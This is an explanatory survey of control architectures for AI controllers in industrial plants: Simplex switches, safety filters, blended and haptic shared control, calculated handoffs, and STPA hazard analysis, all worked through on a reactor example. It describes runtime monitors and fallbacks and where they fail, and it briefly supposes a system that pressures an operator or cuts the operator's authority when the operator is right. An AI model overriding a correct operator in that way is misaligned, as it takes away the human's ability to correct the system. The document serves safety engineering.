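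| Barrier function filter, γ = 0.2 | After 2.9 minutes, at x = 6.7 | The filter reduces the heating gradually; the temperature approaches 20 but doesn't reach it |
| Predictive filter, one-minute steps | After 6 minutes, at x = 16.4 | The filter trims the heating, then applies full cooling; the temperature reaches 20 and stays there |

The switch lets the AI controller run longest without intervention, then disconnects it completely. That suits a broken controller, and one that requests full heating at 18 °C above normal is probably broken. The filters make smaller corrections and keep production going, which suits a good controller whose commands are occasionally slightly too large. If the controller is broken, however, the filters keep the reactor near the edge indefinitely. An engineer using either filter would want to set the edge well below 20 °C above normal, or add a rule that disconnects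 the AI controller after repeated corrections.

Jäger and colleagues prefer switching, which their own design uses. They object that a filter's constraint can turn on and off rapidly near the edge, which makes the command jitter and wears out actuators. The filter's optimisation problem may also have no solution, or the computer may not solve it in time. A switch can jitter too if it takes authority from the AI controller and returns it at the same temperature. The usual remedy is to set a much lower threshold for the return, such as x = 5. The reactor would then spend more than 20 minutes under the fallback controller after each intervention, which is a real drawback if the AI controller was only slightly wrong.

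### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent research tries to make these mechanisms less restrictive without giving up their guarantees. Nesti and colleagues studied how to keep the AI controller separate from its safeguards when they share a chip. The AI controller runs under Linux in one partition, while the fallback, the monitor and the connections to sensors and actuators run in another. The system also switches to the fallback if the AI controller responds too late. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small wheeled rover, and report that the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the learned component.

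Jäger and colleagues used several fallback controllers and computed the safe region while the system was running. This could help in the reactor, where the region extends to 20 with normal feed but only to 15 with warm feed. A fixed monitor must always use 15, but a monitor that measures the feed can use 20 when the feed is normal and won't warm up before a recovery is complete. To reduce computation at run time, Jäger and colleagues calculated a region for each set of conditions in advance. The running monitor then checked the predicted state against every region that might currently apply.

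The test system was a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. It had two fallback controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that could recover from fewer. In 4,000 simulated runs, the main controller's steering was reversed for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. Having both fallbacks available brought only a small gain. The monitor let the robot drift 0.44 m on average before it switched, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the two fallbacks alone.

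On the physical robot, the safe distance came partly from tuning how far ahead the monitor looked, and not from the proof alone. Looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead let the robot stray as much as 11 m from its path. Looking ten periods ahead still allowed three violations in 43 interventions when both fallbacks were in use, while fifteen periods kept the robot within 0.7 m in every configuration. Jäger and colleagues then put a neural network that had learned to drive from human examples in control, with a look-ahead of twelve periods. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the fallback intervened about once per run, for about a second at most. The monitor took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period.

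*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) is a design for self-driving cars that lets the learned and safe components exchange information. For example, the safety layer sends its constraints to the AI component, which can propose a new action before the safety layer overrides it. On the reactor, the safety layer would reject +1 at x = 15, send back the limit of -0.5 and check the next proposal. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every proposal still has to pass the same check.

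The other direction is more controversial, because the safety layer uses the AI component's output. Bansal and colleagues allow this only for functions that neither feed into nor depend on the function the safety layer protects. Their safety layer detects obstacles with its own verified method but uses lane positions from the AI component to work out which obstacles are in the car's path.

They tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs per design in each situation and an AI component that missed a stationary obstacle.

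| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI component alone | Collided in every run | Completed every run |
| Earlier safety layer, without lane information | No collisions, no completed runs | No collisions, 10% of runs completed |
| Safety layer with lane information | No collisions, no completed runs | No collisions, 70% of runs completed |

The researchers tested sending constraints back to the AI component in a separate simulator, and the car found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both directions together in one vehicle.

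Despite its improvement, the new design is riskier than the earlier one when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along any path open to it, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a system failure chance of 75% without a safety layer, 50% with the earlier design and 62.5% with the new one. They consider this case outside either design's guarantee. But in their test system, a single neural network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data. Their definition of independence rules out one function feeding the other, but not a common cause that corrupts both, which is a kind of failure IEC 61511 requires designers to look for.

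These tests show that the mechanisms can run fast enough on small machines and limit the effects of some deliberately induced faults, but none of the tests involved an industrial plant.

### Safety without understanding the AI controller

The strongest claim for this position is that safety need not depend on understanding the AI controller. The design of the reactor's switch rests on no assumption about the AI controller's training, accuracy or aims. As long as the other components work as specified, the safety proof covers every command the AI controller could send at any moment. The plant could replace its reinforcement-learning policy with a language-model agent, and the same proof would apply. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation on Simplex, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another.

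Giving a verified machine the last word is attractive because large neural networks are so difficult to verify directly. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by fourteen academics and engineers, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue against trying to make a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as a language model) the trusted core of a physical system. They would confine it to assisting roles and put a Simplex layer around the learned controller when the system runs. The agenda proposes future work and does not test the complete arrangement.

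Critics can reply that the engineer still has to understand the reactor's equation, the temperature probe, the strength of the cooling and the 6-second switch, because the proof relies on all of them. If the probe reads 7 °C too low, a monitor set to act at 18 °C acts at 25 °C. Supporters accept this but consider it a much better problem to have, because an engineer can calibrate a probe and time a switch, and neither changes when a vendor updates the AI model. Whether the equations match a real plant closely enough is a separate dispute.

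More fundamentally, the machine protects only the limits that someone has written into it. An AI controller that holds the reactor at x = 14 for a whole shift may spoil every batch without triggering the machine. If the limits also apply to manual commands, they can block an operator who has a good reason to exceed them. Supporters of a verified machine can accept a spoiled batch as a business loss and reserve the machine's authority for preventing explosions and injuries. That keeps the machine simple enough to verify, but it doesn't help with most decisions in an ordinary working day, which fall inside its limits.

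## The case for sharing authority or moving it by calculation

Within the limits that a verified machine protects, whether the operator or the AI controller is the better judge can change within a day. The operator may be the better judge after a maintenance crew refits the temperature probe, because the operator knows about the work. At three in the morning, on a steady batch, an AI controller that reads every sensor each second will probably hold the temperature better than a tired operator watching forty loops. Some control theorists therefore want neither to hold authority permanently. A running calculation would set how much weight each command gets, or when control passes between them.

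Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists the traditional ways of dividing work between people and machines: give each task to the more capable party, automate everything possible, or choose the cheapest division. All three fix the division in advance, whereas adaptive automation changes it while the system runs. People and machines can share control by acting on the plant together, or trade it by taking turns.

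### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average of the two commands:

u = αu_human + (1 - α)u_AI

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the operator's share of authority. With α = 0.6, if the operator requests u = -1 and the AI controller requests u = +0.5, the reactor receives 0.6 × (-1) + 0.4 × 0.5 = -0.4.

Most research on blending concerns remotely operated robots. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier ways of assisting a robot's operator amount to this average, with different rules for the weight. In their own scheme, the robot predicts which object the person is reaching for and works out how to get there. Its share of authority, 1 - α, depends on its confidence in the prediction. One formula they give for that confidence is

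c = max(0, 1 - d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. Suppose the reactor makes one product at x = 0 and another at x = 8, and the operator is heating it by hand. The AI controller predicts that the operator is aiming for 8. With D = 8 and α = 1 - c, the AI controller's share is 25% when the temperature reaches 2 and 75% when it reaches 6.

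Distance is a crude guide to the operator's goal because it ignores the path taken so far. Dragan and Srinivasa also tried comparing that path with the best path to each goal. If the path is an inefficient way to reach a goal, the operator probably does not intend that goal. On recordings from their study, this method identified the right object for more of the time than distance did.

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports a study in which eight students guided a robot arm to the farther of two objects. In a "timid" mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached 100%. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The aggressive mode was faster on hard tasks when the robot's prediction was right and much slower when it was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that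 this mode would save time overall only if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. Some students preferred the timid mode on easy tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Eight students are too few to establish the 16% figure, but the results support the paper's conclusion that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in both itself and the user.

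Later designs protect the person's share in different ways. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's weight at 0.8. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) raises the person's weight when no goal known to the robot explains what the person is doing. Under this rule, an operator who starts an unusual cleaning procedure on the reactor would regain authority, because the procedure fits neither product. *BlenDAgger* (2026) raises the person's weight when the two actions diverge, when the learned policy is uncertain or when the person makes a large input. It smooths the weight over time so that the person can react to the change.

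In a plant, rules based on the operator's intent are incomplete because an AI controller can also be wrong about the reactor. It can be certain that the operator wants x = 8 and still be wrong about how to get there because the probe reads 7 °C too low.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), the robot looks for the action with the best expected outcome across all the goals the person might have. Users finished tasks faster and with less input than with a method that predicted one goal and then blended their input with the robot's. They were divided over which method they preferred, because the faster one gave them less control.

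### When the average is unsafe

Blending fails mainly when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose a remotely driven vehicle faces an obstacle, and the operator steers left while the autonomous system steers right. Either command would clear the obstacle, but their average steers straight into it. The set of safe commands is nonconvex, so a straight line between two safe commands can pass through unsafe ones. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, uses cases like this to argue that blending suits only simple situations.

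The reactor as described so far does not have this problem, because the safe values of u at any temperature form one unbroken range, so the average of two safe commands is also safe. But suppose the chemistry were slightly different, so that holding the reactor between x = 4 and x = 6 produced a gum that coats the cooling surfaces, although passing through that range quickly did no harm. If the operator requests r = 2 and the AI controller requests r = 8, an equal blend would hold the reactor at x = 5, where the gum forms.

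*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) traces the failure to blending's hidden assumption that the operator and the autonomous system each have a single likely course of action. Only under that assumption does blending follow from a more general probabilistic model. Trautman's alternative keeps several possible courses for each and selects the most probable combination. Suppose the AI controller assigns probabilities of 0.55 to r = 8 and 0.45 to r = 2, while its model of the operator assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. If the two must agree, the scores are 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 for r = 8 and 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for r = 2. The reactor therefore goes to 2, and 5 is never a candidate. However, the method needs a good model of the operator's possible intentions, and Trautman's 2016 examples are thought experiments.

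Engineers can also blend the probabilities of actions instead of the actions themselves. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) does this in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. With equal weights, the vehicle would go left half the time and right half the time, but never straight on. The weight can vary by state, depending on how much the designer trusts the human's decisions there.

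A third remedy keeps the average and adds a safety filter after it. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) applied this to a robot arm in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study with ten participants, the filter reduced the time spent too close to obstacles without harming task performance, and participants reported more trust in the system. The researchers acknowledge that their solver meets the safety constraint only approximately. On the reactor, a filter would move the blended setpoint of 5 out of the gum-forming range if someone had entered that range as a limit.

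Trautman objects that such safeguards can block an operator who has information the machine lacks. In one example, a robot faces a crowd in front of a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming and sends the robot forward, because the crowd is about to clear. The safeguard detects only a blocked path and ignores the command.

### Sharing control by force

In a car or an aircraft, a person and an automated system can share control through the steering wheel or the stick. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes systems in which the person and a motor both push on the same control, and the vehicle responds only to the control's resulting position. The driver feels which way the motor is pushing and can yield or resist.

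A simple spring model shows how this relates to blending. Suppose the driver holds the wheel like a spring of stiffness k centred on the angle θ_human, and the motor acts like a spring of stiffness K centred on θ_AI. The wheel settles where the two forces balance:

θ = (kθ_human + Kθ_AI)/(k + K)

This is the blending formula again, with α = k/(k + K). If the stiffnesses are equal, α is 0.5, and if the driver grips twice as hard, it rises to 0.67. The driver therefore sets part of the weight through grip and feels any conflict with the motor directly. Abbink and colleagues call the motor's side of this balance the level of haptic authority. If it is too low, the motor gives little help, and if it is too high, the driver can't override the motor.

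There is evidence that guidance through the steering wheel has short-term benefits. In a 2005 study by Griffiths and Gillespie, it improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to watch the road by about 29%. But when objects appeared in the lane, drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it, because the wheel resisted the manoeuvre needed to avoid them. Researchers in Delft later made the wheel softer around the angle that led straight to an obstacle. The driver chose left or right, and the motor then helped to complete the turn. In a driving simulator, this reduced crashes compared with manual steering, and drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

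Abbink and colleagues expect continuous contact with the automation to preserve skill and awareness, but they found no long-term evidence for this. Most of the studies compared haptic control with manual control, not with full automation. The results are even harder to apply to an industrial plant, because a control-room operator usually types a number on a keyboard, which gives no force feedback.

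### Switching as an optimisation

Blending also requires the operator to supply a command continuously, which isn't practical for someone who oversees many loops. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives control to one party at a time and calculates when to switch. It adapts the mathematics of games in which an attacker and a defender seize a system from each other. In Flip-Team, both players have the same total cost to minimise, so the game is equivalent to a decision process with two cooperating agents.

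The system's state includes a label showing whether the human (H) or the AI controller (A) is in control. When the human is in control, the label changes only if both sides agree. When the AI controller is in control, both sides can agree on a handoff, which always succeeds, or the human can attempt an override alone, which succeeds with probability p. A slow interface or arbitration logic could keep p below 1. The human's part in any takeover carries a penalty h, which represents effort, broken attention and the risk of the transition. The AI controller's part in an agreed handoff carries a penalty a.

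Let V_A be the expected future cost if the AI controller has control at the next step, and V_H the cost if the human has it. The difference Δ = V_A - V_H is the extra cost of leaving the AI controller in charge. Three options are then worth comparing:

- Waiting costs V_A.
- Attempting an override costs h + pV_H + (1 - p)V_A.
- An agreed handoff costs h + a + V_H.

An override attempt is at least as good as waiting if h + pV_H + (1 - p)V_A ≤ V_A, which simplifies to pΔ ≥ h, or Δ ≥ h/p. An operator who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, and each adds h, so the expected total is h/p.

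An agreed handoff adds a penalty of a but cannot fail. It is better than an override when a is less than the expected loss from failure, (1 - p)Δ, which means that Δ > a/(1 - p). An override is therefore the best choice only when Δ lies between h/p and a/(1 - p), a range that exists only if p is at least h/(h + a).

In Banik and Hovakimyan's first example, h is 0.35 and a is 0.2, so the minimum p is 0.35/0.55 = 0.636.

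| Chance that an override succeeds, p | Override is as good as waiting from Δ = h/p | Handoff is better than an override above Δ = a/(1 - p) | Range in which an override is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 0.39 to 2.00 |

The minimum assumes that the AI controller will hand over control when this lowers the joint cost. If it won't, a less reliable override can still be useful. For example, an operator with p = 0.5 should attempt an override once Δ reaches 0.70.

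The published switching rule is flawed below the minimum because Banik and Hovakimyan compare both waiting and handing off with an override, but not with each other. A handoff costs less than waiting only if Δ exceeds h + a, which is 0.55 here. With p = 0.4 and Δ = 0.4, their rule selects a handoff, although waiting would cost 0.15 less. The rule is correct above the minimum.

### What the simulations found

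The first example has a single variable and runs for 40 steps. Each step multiplies the error by 0.91 under human control and by 0.94 under the AI controller. The human therefore corrects errors faster, but also costs more to employ. Overrides start to appear in the optimal policy at a p of about 0.68, above 0.636, because the range must be wide enough to contain a value of Δ that occurs in the example. At p = 0.9, an override is optimal in 32 of the 40 steps. At p = 0.55, the computed policy alternates as the costs change. The model adds a penalty for each switch but does not simulate a jolt to the plant.

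All the costs in this example are multiples of x², so x² cancels out and the best decision is the same for a small error as for a large one. This makes the calculation fast, but ignoring the size of the error would be a mistake on the reactor, where control matters far more at x = 19 than at x = 1. Suppose the AI controller holds full heating from x = 10 and the operator can attempt an override once a minute. The first three attempts come at x = 10, 13.2 and 16.6, and by the fourth the reactor has passed the point of no return. With p = 0.7, all three fail 2.7% of the time. The general version of Flip-Team can assign a very high cost to that outcome, but the fast version, which assumes linear equations and quadratic costs, has no point of no return.

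In the second example, the two parties keep a car in its lane. Banik and Hovakimyan compare policies by a bound on total cost that covers every starting position of a given size.

| Policy | Worst-case cost | Reduction from always-AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Always-AI control | 270.19 | Baseline |
| Switching at fixed intervals | 230.20 | 14.8% |
| Always-human control | 222.54 | 17.64% |
| Flip-Team, starting with the AI controller | 219.79 | 18.65% |

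The 18.65% reduction comes mostly from having the better driver in control. Flip-Team lowers the cost by only about 1.2% compared with always-human control. The example also sets p at 0.6, below its own minimum of 0.667, so the gain comes from agreed handoffs, not overrides.

Both examples model the human as a formula with fixed gains, which leaves out fatigue and distraction. Measurements of real people taking control could give quite different values for h and p. Banik and Hovakimyan treat p as known, although a plant would have to estimate it from past interventions, which may be rare. They also assume that the human and the AI controller have the same goals. This matters most when overrides are unreliable, because the optimal policy then depends on the AI controller's agreement to give up control.

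### Estimating trust and workload

A switching rule could be more realistic if it adjusted to the operator's condition during the shift. If a busy operator's takeover penalty h doubled from 0.35 to 0.70, then at p = 0.7 an override would be worth attempting only when Δ was at least 1.0, instead of 0.5. But a controller has to infer workload and trust from the operator's behaviour, because it can't measure them as it measures temperature.

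*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision model in which the true state, here the person's trust and workload, is hidden. A decision aid reports whether something is present, and the model's observations are whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to respond. The model assumes that trust and workload change with the recommendation, the reliability of the previous one, and the amount of information the aid displays, called its transparency. The designer can use transparency as a control input, like the heating in the reactor.

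A stripped-down version with only two levels of trust shows how the estimate changes. Let b be the current probability that trust is high. After observing a response o, the controller updates it by Bayes' rule:

new b = b·P(o|high) / [b·P(o|high) + (1 - b)·P(o|low)]

Suppose b, the probability that an operator's trust is high, is 0.5, and operators reject a setpoint recommendation 10% of the time when trust is high and 60% when it is low. After one rejection, b falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.14. If the recommendation then proves correct, and this restores trust in 20% of low-trust operators, b rises to about 0.31. The controller might display its full temperature forecast when trust is low, unless the operator's slow responses suggest that they are already overloaded.

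However, a rejection is ambiguous evidence of how much an operator trusts the AI controller. An operator who usually trusts it may still reject r = 10 because of the refitted probe, and be right to do so. A system that treated the rejection as a lack of trust might try to persuade the operator, or reduce the operator's share of authority, when the operator was right.

A model also needs to include operators' confidence in themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which is closer to industrial control than a robot arm is. Participants could run parts of the plant automatically or by hand. The researchers recorded these choices, along with participants' ratings of their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A rule that estimates only trust would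 treat two operators with the same trust in the automation as identical, even though they may act differently if only one of them feels able to do the job manually.

### Knowing who is in control

The argument for sharing or moving authority is that fixed roles can leave control with whichever party is worse at the moment. Moving authority helps more when the better party changes often. In the car example, the human was better nearly throughout, so a fixed role gave most of the benefit.

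The main objection is that operators may not know who is in control. In the aggressive mode, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users followed the robot's movements without realising they were no longer steering. This did no harm because the predicted path matched what they wanted. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) adds that users often lose control authority when the robot is highly confident, and that confidence estimates are noisy.

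On the reactor, the same confusion could be dangerous. Suppose the temperature is at x = 15 and the operator commands full cooling, u = -2, while the AI controller, misled by a faulty probe, requests +1. With α = 0.5 the reactor receives -0.5, and the temperature rises by 1 °C per minute. Full cooling would have lowered it by 0.5 °C per minute. The operator sees the reactor heating up and may reasonably conclude that the cooling system has failed. They could then spend several minutes checking pumps when the real cause is the blending weight set in the software.

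Supporters answer that a good design makes the allocation visible. Haptic control lets the driver feel it, and a control-room screen could display α, or the name of the party in control, beside the temperature. Abbink and colleagues describe an aviation design that returns most of the authority to the pilot after a sustained firm push on the stick. A reactor could have a button that sets α to 1 immediately, whatever the calculation recommends. This would answer the objection in an emergency, but only by giving final authority back to the operator.

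## The case for designing the whole control structure instead of dividing tasks

A button that gives the operator full authority over the reactor helps only if the operator has a reason to press it. If a temperature probe reads too low, the operator, the AI controller and the safety switch all rely on the wrong temperature, and changing which of them has final authority doesn't fix the probe. Some safety engineers would therefore first work out which commands and information keep the reactor safe, and decide who does what as part of that design, rather than start by choosing between human and machine.

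The best-known version of this view is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Safety engineers have traditionally treated accidents as chains of failures and tried to prevent them with more reliable parts or barriers between the links. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson accepts that such chains occur but argues that they leave out much of what goes wrong in automated plants. Software can work as its developers intended and still be unsafe in a particular plant, and operators often choose the wrong action because they misunderstand the state of the process. STAMP instead treats an accident as a loss of control, in which the system as a whole fails to enforce a constraint such as "the reactor must stay below the point of no return".

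### Control beyond the control room

STAMP extends the feedback loop upwards from the valve to the government. Managers control operators through procedures and targets, regulators control companies through rules and inspections, and a vendor controls an AI system by updating its model. Each sends commands down and needs feedback from below. If the vendor never hears which setpoints operators had to override, it is controlling the AI system open-loop.

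Leveson gives each controller a responsibility and the authority to issue certain commands, and holds it accountable partly through feedback. An operator responsible for stopping a bad AI setpoint therefore needs a command that stops it and a display that shows it. Leveson also expects AI to make the supervisor's job harder, though she says this in passing and does not present it as a finding.

Sometimes a change to the equipment matters more than any division of authority. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper from MIT, ranks eliminating hazards and designing for controllability among the most effective approaches to safety. If engineers raised the reactor's maximum cooling from 2 to 3 °C per minute, the point of no return would move from x = 20 to x = 30, above the trip at 25. A human or a machine could then recover the reactor from any temperature below the trip.

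### One system made of two

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods reached a similar position by studying how people make decisions with computers. In 1983 they described a person and a machine as a single joint cognitive system when both work on the same problem. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods argued that designers should judge the pair by its joint performance, which depends on how the two fit together as well as how good each is alone.

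Woods's example is an expert system that offers a solution for its user to accept or override. The user formally makes the final decision, but may never override the machine if the consequences of doing so wrongly would be too serious for them. Some users protect themselves by rejecting every solution. Woods called this a double bind between responsibility and authority. He preferred machines that supply evidence and help a person reach a decision.

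An operator and an AI detector can catch fewer problems together when the detector is more sensitive. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 100 feed deliveries is bad, and a detector flags 95% of the bad deliveries and 5% of the good ones. Only 16% of its flags are correct. If the operator learns this and investigates half of the flags, the two together catch about 48% of bad deliveries. A second detector flags 80% of bad deliveries and only 0.5% of good ones, so 62% of its flags are correct. If the operator then investigates 95% of its flags, they catch 76% of bad deliveries.

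### STPA on the reactor

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns STAMP into a four-step procedure, which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains for practising engineers. In the version of the reactor used here, an AI controller writes the setpoint r and the operator can override it. The feed sometimes turns warm and adds 0.5 °C per minute.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the plant's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury (L-1), a damaged reactor (L-2) or a spoiled batch (L-3). A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A faulty probe can cause a hazard but isn't one itself. Here the worst case is warm feed, which lowers the point of no return from 20 to 15 °C above normal. The first hazard is therefore "the reactor is more than 15 °C above normal" (H-1, can lead to all three losses). Another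 is "the reactor is outside the temperature range the batch needs" (H-2, leads to L-3). Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the reactor must stay below x = 15".

The analyst draws the control structure with the controllers in order of authority, commands running down and feedback running up. A command arrow shows that a command can be sent, not that the recipient will obey it. Each controller's responsibilities then determine what information and feedback it needs.

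| Responsibility | What the controller has to know | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller: lower r when the feed turns warm | Whether the feed is warm | Feed temperature |
| Operator: override the AI controller if it does not | Whether the feed is warm, and which setpoint is in force | Feed temperature, current r and its source |
| Vendor: correct the AI model after a bad setpoint | When and why operators overrode it | A log of overrides |

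If the plant has no feed thermometer, the analyst has already found a design flaw without considering a single breakdown.

**Unsafe control actions.** Leveson and Thomas give four ways a command can be unsafe, and each entry must state the conditions that make the command unsafe. For example, suppose r is 14. With normal feed, the reactor settles at 14. With warm feed, the loop eventually needs more cooling than the plant can supply. The temperature passes 15 after about two and a half minutes, and the reactor trips after about 31 minutes.

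| Type | AI controller writes r | Operator overrides r |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | It leaves r at 14 when the feed turns warm | The operator leaves the AI controller's r = 14 in force when the feed turns warm |
| Provided | It raises r from 0 to 14 while the feed is warm | The AI controller has correctly cut r to 0, and the operator overrides this with 14 while the feed is warm |
| Wrong timing or order | It lowers r only after the reactor has passed 15 with warm feed | The operator enters r = 0 before disconnecting the AI controller, which writes 14 again |
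| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It cuts r to 0, then restores 14 while the feed is still warm | The operator's r = 14, harmless with normal feed, stays in force after the feed turns warm and blocks the AI controller's cut |

All eight can lead to H-1. The right-hand column covers the override, which is a command like any other and can itself be unsafe. The last type does not apply in the handbook's example of a flight crew switching off an automatic brake controller, because switching off is a momentary command. It applies here because the override lasts until the operator releases it, which can be too long.

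The earlier rule that rejects setpoints above 10 would prevent all these cases. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list them anyway, because a safeguard may not work when needed. Each listed case then becomes a requirement, for instance that the AI controller must lower r to 10 or less within two minutes of the feed turning warm.

**Loss scenarios.** The analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or its information about the plant may be wrong. In one scenario for the reactor, the thermometer, the averaging software and the AI controller all work as specified, but the AI controller receives the feed temperature as a ten-minute average. Two and a half minutes after the feed turns warm, the average has moved only a quarter of the way to the new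 temperature, so r stays at 14 while the reactor passes 15.

The analyst must also look for safe commands that never take effect. For example, the AI controller might send r = 0 to a loop that someone has left in manual mode.

### False beliefs and conflicting commands

In STAMP, a controller's process model is its picture of the plant's current state, how the plant responds to commands, and what the other controllers are doing. An operator's process model is a set of beliefs. When applied to an AI controller, "belief" is shorthand for stored values and relationships learned in training.

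An operator builds a process model from screens, training, conversation and past shifts. The model can be wrong when a dangerous condition resembles a familiar one, as when operators at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant thought the alarms during a restart were normal. In the reactor, eight minutes after the feed turns warm, the temperature is at 16 and rising by only 0.1 °C per minute. An operator could reasonably conclude that the control loop has the temperature under control, although even full cooling can no longer bring it back down.

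The AI controller's process model fails differently from the operator's. If its training data contained no warm feed, it may predict that the reactor will settle at 14 whatever the feed temperature. It may also assume that its last command took effect, which Leveson and Thomas describe as a common flaw, especially where no feedback confirms the result. A screen marking the current point of no return would help the operator, but the AI controller needs training data that includes warm feed and a signal showing whether the loop is in manual.

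Two controllers with accurate readings can still interfere with each other. Suppose warm feed has left the reactor at a steady 2.5 °C above its target, and both the operator and the AI controller can add a correction to r. Each lowers r by 2.5, which would be exactly right if the other did nothing. Together they lower it by 5, and the reactor settles 2.5 °C too cold. If both keep waiting for it to settle and then correcting again, it alternates between 2.5 °C too warm and 2.5 °C too cold indefinitely. Yet each controller would pass a test if it were tested alone. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to AI systems, notes that a loop can produce an unsafe command even when every component in it is operating properly.

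Leveson and Thomas compare several ways to arrange two controllers. When the controllers work in parallel, both can act quickly, but each may assume the other has dealt with a problem. A chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but the controller at the top reacts more slowly and depends on the one below. A third design adds a bypass that lets the operator command the equipment directly in an emergency. The bypass needs a rule that stops the AI controller from sending commands at the same time.

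### What published analyses have found

Wataru Suzuki's 2025 master's thesis at MIT applied STPA to the planned semi-automatic operation of Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, a high-speed railway. In one scenario, the system does not detect a passenger between the train and the platform doors at departure. In another, spoken instructions conflict with signals and delay the driver's response. Suzuki argues that methods based on failures might overlook these scenarios because neither requires a component to fail. The same year, a team that included Leveson and the two developers of Flip-Team, Banik and Hovakimyan, applied STPA to a pilotless aircraft that uses a camera and printed markers to take off and land vertically. They identified unsafe commands and proposed remedies, but they say only that they expect a safety benefit.

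Other work extends the analysis to the training and upkeep of AI. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) examines a system in which language models call other software, and treats the data scientists who modify those models as controllers whose changes can be missing, incorrect or late. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the procedure to reinforcement learning, where behaviour emerges from training and analysts cannot simply trace a command to a component that someone designed. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) is closer to industrial plants and concerns an AI aid that shows operators how hydrogen spreads. It argues for STPA on the grounds that AI adds complex interactions among equipment, people and procedures.

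The best direct comparison comes from a fertiliser plant without any AI. Leveson describes a blind study from 2022 that compared STPA with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, in which a team looks for deviations such as "no flow". Experienced teams analysed the same carbon dioxide removal system without knowing about an incident there. Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a seal gas supply when another unit tripped. The lack of that cutoff had contributed to a hydrogen fire.

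That is respectable evidence that a careful conventional study can miss an interaction. But the comparison covers only one system, and John Thomas, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. It doesn't show how much STPA would add in a plant with an AI controller.

### Numbers, analysts and the running plant

A company that must show that its protection layers reduce a risk by a factor of 1,000 can't get that figure from STPA, which considers the worst case and assigns no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random, so a failure rate for them means little. That argument is reasonable for a new AI controller with no operating record. But a manager who can afford only one of two safeguards still wants to know which accident is more likely, and STPA ranks scenarios only by the losses they lead to. It is more useful for checking the company's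 own risk calculations, because it can reveal that two supposedly independent layers share a probe.

The results also depend heavily on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action provably complete, but that claim doesn't extend to the conditions that make an action unsafe. An analyst who never thinks of warm feed could fill in the whole table and miss the accident. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe auditing a government-funded analysis that disappointed its sponsor despite a very talented team. Supporters have responded with a standard, SAE J3307, and with more structured methods. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, formalizes how scenarios are written so that reviewers can find gaps. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models worked through the checklist effectively,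 though engineers still had to review the output.

Leveson blames a common weakness in published comparisons of STPA and HAZOP on inexperienced STPA teams. She may be right, but a method is hard to test if its poor results are always blamed on the analyst.

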